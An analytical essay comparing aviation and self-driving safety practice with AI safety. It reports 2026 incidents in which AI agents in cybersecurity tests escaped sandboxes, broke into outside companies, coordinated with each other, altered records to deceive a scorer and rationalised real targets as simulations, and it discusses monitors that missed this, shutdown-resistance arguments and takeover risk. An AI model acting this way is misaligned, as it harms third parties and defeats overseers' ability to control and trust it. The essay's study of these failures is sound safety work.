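The contractors in Arizona seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco first classified the collision as minor and did not work out what had happened until early the next morning. Staff did not follow Cruise's written plan for such emergencies because it was "too manually intensive". A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did so.

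Cruise's crisis team focused on convincing the media that the other driver was to blame. The company kept its fleet running, and its chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare "edge case".

By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its people knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed it. The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another agency and never from Cruise. Cruise had tried to show the DMV the full video, but internet problems interfered, and nobody explained what the officials might have missed. Journalists got a video that ended at the impact. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

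The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis later in 2024.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Koopman agrees that the failure to disclose, more than the collision, was arguably why Cruise had to shut down, but he thinks this explanation lets the engineers off too lightly. The firm had excluded safety engineering from its investigation, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both company-commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

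### How much of the difference was in the cars

Cruise's collision does not show that its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. By the benchmark Waymo uses for San Francisco, human drivers have one crash with a serious injury every 2.6 million miles, and Cruise's cars had driven several million miles without a driver. That is also too few miles to show how Cruise's cars compared with Waymo's.

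A Waymo collision in January 2026 partly shows how the two companies' responses differed. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, causing minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately. NTSB investigators report that a remote employee called 911 and only later directed the car to move to the kerb. Waymo told the regulator the same day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school.

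The Santa Monica collision was much easier to handle, because the child fell clear of the car and walked away. Still, the most important difference after impact was a design choice toFkeep Waymo's car in place until a person had looked, whereas Cruise's car moved before anyone had. Waiting required remote staff who could respond quickly and knew when to call for help, but no great advance in AI.

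Remote staff alone are not a dependable safeguard, as the wrong answer in Austin showed. A company that relies on them needs to check how often they are wrong and give them enough information to answer correctly. Koopman would also have kept a safety driver in each Cruise car for longer. He thinks Cruise removed the drivers for business and publicity reasons, even though its cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews.

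Rapid growth alone probably doesn't explain Cruise's troubles. The DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, but Waymo has also expanded quickly. Waymo reports that it went from about two million miles a week in late 2025 to more than four million later. A company can probably grow fast without disaster if it corrects faults faster than it adds exposure, though Waymo's return to the freeways suggests that it sometimes misjudges when a correction has worked.

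The California agency that regulated both companies suspended Cruise altogether but removed only Waymo's permission to use freeways. It wants evidence that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it restores that permission. Waymo's penalty was narrower partly because the event was less serious. A narrow penalty also requires the regulator to have enough reliable information to tell which part of the service is dangerous, and Cruise had not provided that information.

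No one can measure exactly how much each factor contributed to the difference between the companies. The design of the car, including the decision to let it move without waiting for a person, was probably the main cause of the injury, but Cruise's reporting mattered more in ending the service. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it might have faced only a temporary suspension and a recall, and been able to correct the fault.

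Luu, who wrote a detailed summary of the law firm's report, says that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies and was probably more open than at most of the large ones. If that is right, AI companies that adopt aviation's habit of testing and correction will also have to adopt habits of disclosure that their industry lacks.

### A narrow task in the company's own cars

Waymo's record is evidence that learned software can become safer than people at a difficult task, but driving suits iterative engineering unusually well. Nearly everyone agrees that a collision is a loss, engineers can count collisions per mile, and decades of human driving provide a standard to beat. A general-purpose AI that gives legal advice and manages a company's accounts has no obvious unit like the mile for measuring how often it fails.

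Waymo also develops the software, owns the cars and operates the service. It can use its own data to find a fault, then update every car without asking a customer. Most AI developers, like the warehouse robot's manufacturer, can only partly observe what operators do with their product.

Until Waymo's engineers can fix a fault, they can bar the cars from driving in floods or on freeways. The restriction works even while the planner is faulty, because a car needs a road and the company controls which roads it may use. Software that can act anywhere on the internet is harder to restrict in this way.

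The damage from one taxi is also limited. The Cruise collision was terrible for the woman, but engineers and regulators could still investigate it and stop the fleet, whereas a more capable AI might cause failures that nobody can undo. A fault in shared software could affect thousands of cars in the same week, but each car could harm only people near it, and people could take the cars off the road.

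## The AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

Software agents are harder to confine than taxis. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' computer systems during testing. In the best-documented cases, the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agents away from other systems. They also switch off many of the safeguards included in the versions customers use, to measure the model's full ability.

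### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI's August technical report shows that its staff had earlier chances to stop them.

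| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
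| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads staff to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI stopped the test 22 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents getting around the internet restrictions. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents were communicating, although other staff had seen them do it.

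OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

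Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first said they were after the test's solutions. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get around.

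OpenAI has since shut down the research model that did most of the damage, tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring to the agents' written reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter more than the added monitoring, because staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

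### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. The search began on 23 July and found three cases by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August it found a fourth case, from January, and disclosed it on 9 September in a longer assessment of the models' behaviour.

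All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
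| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

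By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had also missed it, partly because it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. Agents had entered real systems in six of the 141,006 runs it first searched, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of those six.

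On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) added cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable",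 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

Less is public about the other two developers, Meta and Google. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed a similar breakout, and the Indian Express reported three affected companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

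### LeCun's explanation

LeCun told Fortune in October that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei 'deluded', Fortune reports*). He added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

Much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed. It had instructed Claude to find a hidden piece of information but never specified which systems were off limits. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products.

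This explanation is close to the diagnosis Leveson would make, because LeCun blames the system's design and the people overseeing it rather than a faulty component. It is harder to reconcile with his remark to Fridman that AI needs better systems rather than specific provisions for safety. A sandbox is such a provision, and it does not improve the AI inside it, just as the casing that contains a broken fan blade does not improve the engine.

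A flaw in the sandbox cannot explain the British case, however, because the testers had opened the connection themselves. OpenAI's agents were also probably not doing exactly what people had asked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also altered parts of their own records to deceive the scorer.

LeCun could reply that the agents were still pursuing the score their developers had set. OpenAI's findings partly support this. During training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards by finding answers in unintended ways, and did so more often as training went on. But in that case, training had changed how the model behaved, and a better sandbox would only have limited the consequences.

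### What Anthropic found in its models

In July, Anthropic also thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have taken those statements at face value. It now describes two kinds of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it persists with a task even when doing so could cause harm.

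To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the original evidence to other copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

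Anthropic then gave several models a simulated test that they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Sonnet 5. The models faced the same kind of test, so the sandbox can't explain differences this large.

The percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that decided its surroundings were fake was right. In the original incidents, one model stopped by itself, but it usually continued the attack when researchers reran that case, so its stopping is less reassuring than it might be.

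An open connection made the incidents possible, but the model's response to it affected how much harm followed, so a purely external explanation is incomplete. LeCun accepts part of this. According to 金融界, he said in Seoul that fine-tuning alone cannot fully constrain LLMs and that objective-driven AI could check safety constraints before it acts.

That check might have prevented these incidents, depending on the constraint. A guardrail against entering real companies' systems would fail, like the warehouse robot's, if the world model wrongly represented the company as part of a simulation. A list of permitted machines would work better, because the agent would not have to judge what is real. But somebody would have to write the list, and Anthropic's instructions did not include one.

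### Why the hazard remained

A system-safety analyst would examine both the open connection and the model's behaviour, and ask why nobody had controlled either. The hazard was an agent that had been told to attack and could reach real systems. This hazard existed at Anthropic from at least January, and several controls failed to remove it.

Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection before the tests, but neither checked it adequately. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. If Anthropic had noticed the January case at the time, it could have checked Irregular's other tests before the incidents that began in April.

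One of Anthropic's monitors, which was supposed to be an independent check, would also have missed the most serious case. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to make the same mistake as the model and treat the surroundings as simulated. When they removed the reasoning, it flagged about half.

Even the misaligned behaviour had organisational causes. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks it was a mistake to leave the exercises out. It had also been producing training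 tasks faster than it could check them, and some reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about flawed tasks.

This analysis combines LeCun's explanation with Anthropic's, but it has the advantage of hindsight. Staff at a large lab see many odd results that lead to nothing. A list of missed controls also does not show which one mattered most, or how to train a model to take unwelcome evidence seriously, a technical problem that Anthropic says it has not solved.

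### How the investigations compare with aviation's

The labs learned from one another quickly. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and later tested its own models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. It now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the agents while they work. It also wants them to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false.

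OpenAI and Anthropic also published a lot about these cases. OpenAI's technical report runs to 37 pages and the outside analysis to 91, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic released a transcript of the Mythos 5 case for others to study.

But the companies decided who could investigate and what the investigators could examine. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study. Their remit excluded OpenAI's training incidents, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they kept in mind that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

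Anthropic gave METR broader terms: an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. In October, METR also reported that one of its staff and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. This resembles an aviation regulator testing a repair, except that METR cannot order OpenAI to fix what it finds.

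Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB can only recommend changes, which the FAA can then make compulsory. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, for a similar federal body that could compel AI companies to provide documents and testimony. They argue that no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

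*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation also collects reports of near misses. What OpenAI observed in May would have been one. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

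American politicians have begun to ask for more information and oversight. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to the privacy association IAPP. CyberScoop reports that Hawley also demanded detailed internal communications, and that OpenAI replied that it had already investigated extensively and published its findings. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an official investigation. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes two bills, one to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits of the most powerful ones.

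### Robinson's nuclear model and the European investigations

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and called for AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. In The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the alternative as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster.

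Robinson's proposal directly challenges the turbojet argument because it would replace much of the learning from failure with precautions. It fits the events of June, when one decision by on-call staff let a dangerous test continue. But precautions themselves contributed to the nuclear accidents at Fermi and Three Mile Island, so nuclear plants are not a simple model to copy. A reactor's design also changes little over decades, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. They would probably have to release fewer to plan as carefully as Robinson wants.

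OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The same week, it shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. That decision supports LeCun's premise that developers will not deploy a machine they cannot make safe. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage before any decision about deployment, and most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

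LeCun accepts rules for AI products but opposes them for research and development, so break-ins that happen during testing are awkward for his position. They may also be a problem for European regulators. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers are closer to the FAA's than any that American regulators have over AI. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model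 on sale but not the test in which it broke into another company.

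## Whether learning from failure can work for more capable AI

The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 took credentials and data, but people could still switch them off, investigate and change the tests. Iterative engineering depends on people being able to correct failures in this way. LeCun and his critics disagree about whether more capable AI will keep failing in ways that people can survive and understand, and whether anyone will have the time and power to correct those failures.

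### When the first failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. According to Ethics Unwrapped, they concluded that nobody knows how to make such a machine's actions match people's interests.

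In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky argues that trial and error would not solve this. He accepts that engineers can learn from weaker AI, but says they will eventually have to rely on those lessons to control a machine that could kill everyone. They can't rehearse this, because a failed rehearsal would be fatal. He compares relying on those lessons to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, when a thief might well return the ten dollars and wait for the billion.

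One of his examples from space engineering is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which was designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, when the lander had been working on Mars for about six years, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. The example bears on LeCun's proposal to deal with badly chosen objectives through a mechanism for changing them quickly, because the Viking 1 update disabled the mechanism that engineers needed to correct it.

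LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that superintelligence is "not going to be an event". He expects developers to work up to it through less capable machines. Many groups will do this at the same time, he argued, so if one group's AI goes rogue, others can use theirs to stop it. In 2019, he claimed that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue one would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

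Yudkowsky answers that gradual events can still be too fast to learn from. Germany invaded France in 1940 one battalion at a time, but France had no chance to rebuild its fortifications in the right place. He also thinks people would have to get the AI police right the first time, because superintelligent machines might bargain with one another and find that they all do better by ignoring people. This second reply is more speculative, since nobody knows how such machines would bargain.

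Small steps help if the risk of each step falls faster than the number of steps rises. Suppose one large jump in ability has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Twenty small steps with a 1% chance each would carry a total risk of about 18%, only slightly less. But if engineers learn enough from the first step to reduce the risk of each later one to 0.1%, the total is about 3%. LeCun is in effect predicting the second result. Yudkowsky doubts it because one of the steps leads from machines that could not overpower people to machines that could, and lessons from before that step may not apply after it.

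The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there may be a critical first attempt, but expects people to learn a lot beforehand from experiments. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argues that the real disagreement is about how much of this learning will carry over, and that the essay doesn't settle this. The space probes don't settle it either. They show that careful engineers can fail at a first attempt, but Viking 1 landed on Mars and worked there for years. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise considers important parts of the book's argument unresolved.

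Part of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment, while Stuart Russell was not. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths. An aircraft maker can use what it learns from a crash to improve the next aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

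### Who would deploy it untested?

LeCun also thinks nobody would turn on a superintelligent machine without testing it, but testing protects people only if every developer does it carefully. He told Fridman that AI breakthroughs spread quickly, and that other groups reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. This rapid spread makes it less likely that one company will get far ahead, but it also increases the number of people who could build something dangerous. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of testing a machine properly, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%.

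Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a better reason for optimism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also expect that AI will have to work reliably in less important tasks long before anyone gives it control over something important. This is plausible for a hospital, which must protect its patients and can be sued. It is less reassuring for agents on a developer's own computers, since the agents of 2026 reached external systems that nobody had decided to let them use.

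### Testing something that can respond to the test

A fan blade that cracks under a certain load on a test stand will crack under the same load in flight. An engine has no beliefs about where it is, so its makers only need to reproduce the right physical conditions to test it. An AI agent, however, may behave differently depending on what it concludes about its situation. Several of Anthropic's models treated real systems as part of a simulation, and some of OpenAI's agents altered their own records to deceive a scorer.

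Suppose an agent does something harmful on one task in 100 when it believes the task is real, and never when it believes it is being tested. It recognises 99% of tests and never mistakes a real task for a test. In 10,000 tests, the testers would see one harmful act on average, so they would estimate the rate at about one in 10,000. The rate in actual use would be 100 times higher. Running a million tests would make the testers more confident in their estimate but would not correct it.

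AI testers can copy an agent, return it to an earlier moment and change one detail at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This is a large advantage over engine testers, who can't restart a broken engine from the second before it failed.

Objective-driven AI might offer another advantage, because engineers could read part of its objective instead of inferring it from behaviour. But LeCun wrote in 2019 that autonomous AI would need "a trainable part in their objective", so that its handlers could teach it to behave. Engineers would have to test the trained part much as they test an LLM, and the machine might still recognise the tests.

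### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun's main answer to fears about AI that resists control is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He often cites orangutans, which he considers nearly as smart as people but which do not form hierarchies because they are not social. People evolved to want power because they are a social species, he argues, and engineers need not build that desire into a machine.

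Russell thinks this misses the danger. In the 2019 debate, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some chance of switching it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, then

expected reward without pressing the button = 1 − p

expected reward after pressing the button = 1

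The robot does best by pressing the button whenever p is greater than zero, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. It does this without hatred, a survival instinct or any interest in power.

LeCun replied that engineers would obviously include a safeguard, and that Russell might as well worry about cars without brakes. If the objective includes a penalty of c for disabling the person, pressing the button has an expected reward of 1 − c, so the robot presses it only if c is less than p. Since p is a probability, any penalty above 1 prevents the robot from pressing it.

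But that penalty applies only to disabling the person. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had co-written the debated article with LeCun, suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. A robot that locks itself in the kitchen also gets an expected reward of 1, so engineers would need another penalty for locked doors. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such exceptions to write into an objective, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI before they had finished.

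LeCun also noted that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is a good argument for giving machines small tasks with a clear end. It would not help much with a machine whose task is to keep a company profitable, because that task never ends.

The orangutans are weaker evidence. They show that a fairly intelligent animal can lack a drive to dominate, but Russell's robot lacks one too. LeCun argues that goals an agent adopts as a means to something else must be much weaker than hard-wired ones, because otherwise orangutans would also seek power. But a solitary animal may have little to gain from controlling others, while a robot with an off switch has a reason to control anyone who could use it.

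Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 1 to its owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −2. If it acts without letting the owner stop it, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1. If it lets the owner switch it off, and the owner does so only when the plan is bad, the expected value rises to 0.7. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. This reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that it is right or decides that its owner is a poor judge.

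Bengio liked this approach but was less convinced by LeCun's suggestion that equally powerful AI could set the objectives of a machine too clever for people to manage. He said that trained critics tend to be biased, and that optimising a system against a fixed critic does not work. This resembles Byrnes's worry that a planner will find the errors in its cost module. Bengio did not think the problem was hopeless, but he wanted much more research on it and perhaps new policies.

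### Bengio's AI without goals

Bengio has since proposed building AI that does not pursue goals. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, is developing what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true without trying to bring anything about. People could use it to estimate how likely another AI's plan is to cause serious harm, and block the plan if the probability is too high. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research has made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

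Scientist AI would do a similar job to LeCun's guardrails, but as a separate system with no task of its own. If it really had no goals, it would have no motive to deceive its testers. It could still make wrong predictions, like the warehouse robot's world model, and someone would have to decide which harms to ask about and how much risk to allow.

Companies mostly want AI that does things, which limits the appeal of a pure predictor. Bengio now believes that engineers can turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice. They also worry that the design will arrive too late, because the leading companies are moving fast and keeping up with them is expensive.

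### How long engineers have to learn

Jet engine makers could apply lessons from past failures because their designs changed slowly. Engines designed in the late 1960s were still flying after 2001, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Anthropic's four break-ins in 2026 involved four different models, and the company discovered the earliest case only after newer models had caused their own incidents. If an AI model stays at the frontier for six months and an engine type flies for 30 years, engineers have 60 times as long to study the engine.

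AI builds up experience much faster than engines do. A model that carries out 100 million tasks a day will complete about 18 billion in six months. A fault that affects one task in a million would appear about 100 times a day, so engineers might find it within hours. But heavy use doesn't help with a fault that users fail to recognise, or with a harm that takes a year to develop.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak compares AI with aviation. He notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. At that rate, about 9% a year, the risk would fall by only 60% in a decade. Barak suggests that AI might go from the equivalent of a bicycle to that of a spaceship in the same period. AI developers also have no single outcome to track, whereas aviation can track whether an aircraft landed safely.

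Barak agrees with LeCun that safety is partly a matter of capability, that companies will invest in it as AI takes on more critical work, and that there will be no single moment when human-level AI arrives. But the last point worries him, because companies will keep deploying AI as it improves. By the time AI is good enough to solve the safety problem, it will already be doing work in which failure could cause enormous harm. Institutions also adopt fixes slowly. Researchers knew about weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, in 1996, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

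Barak expects future AI to be largely a scaled-up version of today's, which would make today's lessons useful. LeCun expects a different design to replace LLMs. If he is right, engineers may have to relearn much of what they know, since Downer's account of aviation suggests that they can learn little about a radically different design from experience with an earlier one. LeCun's case for a new design therefore weakens his case for relying on accumulated experience. If a new design is needed, people may also have longer to prepare. Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026) reports that LeCun repeated his forecast in New Delhi in February.

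### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

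Amodei followed this in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI exceeds human ability. Several of these ideas have close equivalents in aviation.

| Proposal | Nearest equivalent in aviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: compulsory risk assessments and outside testing | Certification tests | An agent may recognise the tests |
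| Amodei: outside evaluators working inside the companies | Investigators with access to staff and records | Evaluators may see a danger without being able to stop it |
| Amodei: government power to block risky training | Orders that ground an aircraft | Officials must recognise the risk before training starts |
| Amodei: a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Years of service before a major redesign | Some faults take longer to find |
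| Altman and Brockman: limits that rise as safeguards improve | Limits on how far twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport | Nobody has an agreed measure of the safeguards |

The power to block training would probably matter most. It would apply before a model goes on sale, when the 2026 break-ins happened, and would not depend on a company's willingness to act against its own interests. LeCun opposes this kind of rule on research.

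A wait of 60 to 90 days is short by aviation's standards but could still be useful. OpenAI stopped its test nearly eight weeks after the first sign of trouble, so a wait of this length might have been long enough to catch that problem. It would have been too short to catch Anthropic's January case, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Waymo's school-bus fault also lasted about three months before the company sent out even a partial correction.

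Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to aviation practice than it may look. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people's own abilities grow. The FAA similarly allowed twin-engine aircraft to fly further from an airport as their engines proved more dependable. Faisal also quotes the two executives as warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. LeCun, by contrast, thinks better AI will be safer because it is more controllable.

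The FAA could relax its limits because it could measure what it cared about, the rate at which engines shut down in flight. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants safeguards in place before each increase in ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. But perplexity measures the model's power, not the quality of its safeguards. It is as if the FAA had decided how far an aircraft was allowed to fly by measuring the thrust of its engines. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it.

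### Who sets the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not trust the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that keep every company in its current position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar accusation from a different political position, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

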